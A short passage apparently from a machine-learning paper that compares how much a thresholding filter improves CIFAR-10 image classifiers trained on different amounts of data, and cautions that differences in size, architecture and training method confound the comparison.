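An experiment that varied data and nonlinearity together could test this, and Schmidt and colleagues ran one on MNIST with their thresholding filters. On CIFAR-10, the results of Amini and colleagues allow only a rough comparison. Their threshold added 1.25 points to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 alone, 0.7 points to the network that Wang and colleagues trained with 50 million synthetic images, and 1.6 points to the one that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million images. The gain does not shrink steadily with more data,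 as it should if the threshold only made up for missing images. But the three networks also differ in size, architecture and training method, and any of these differences could hide such a trend.
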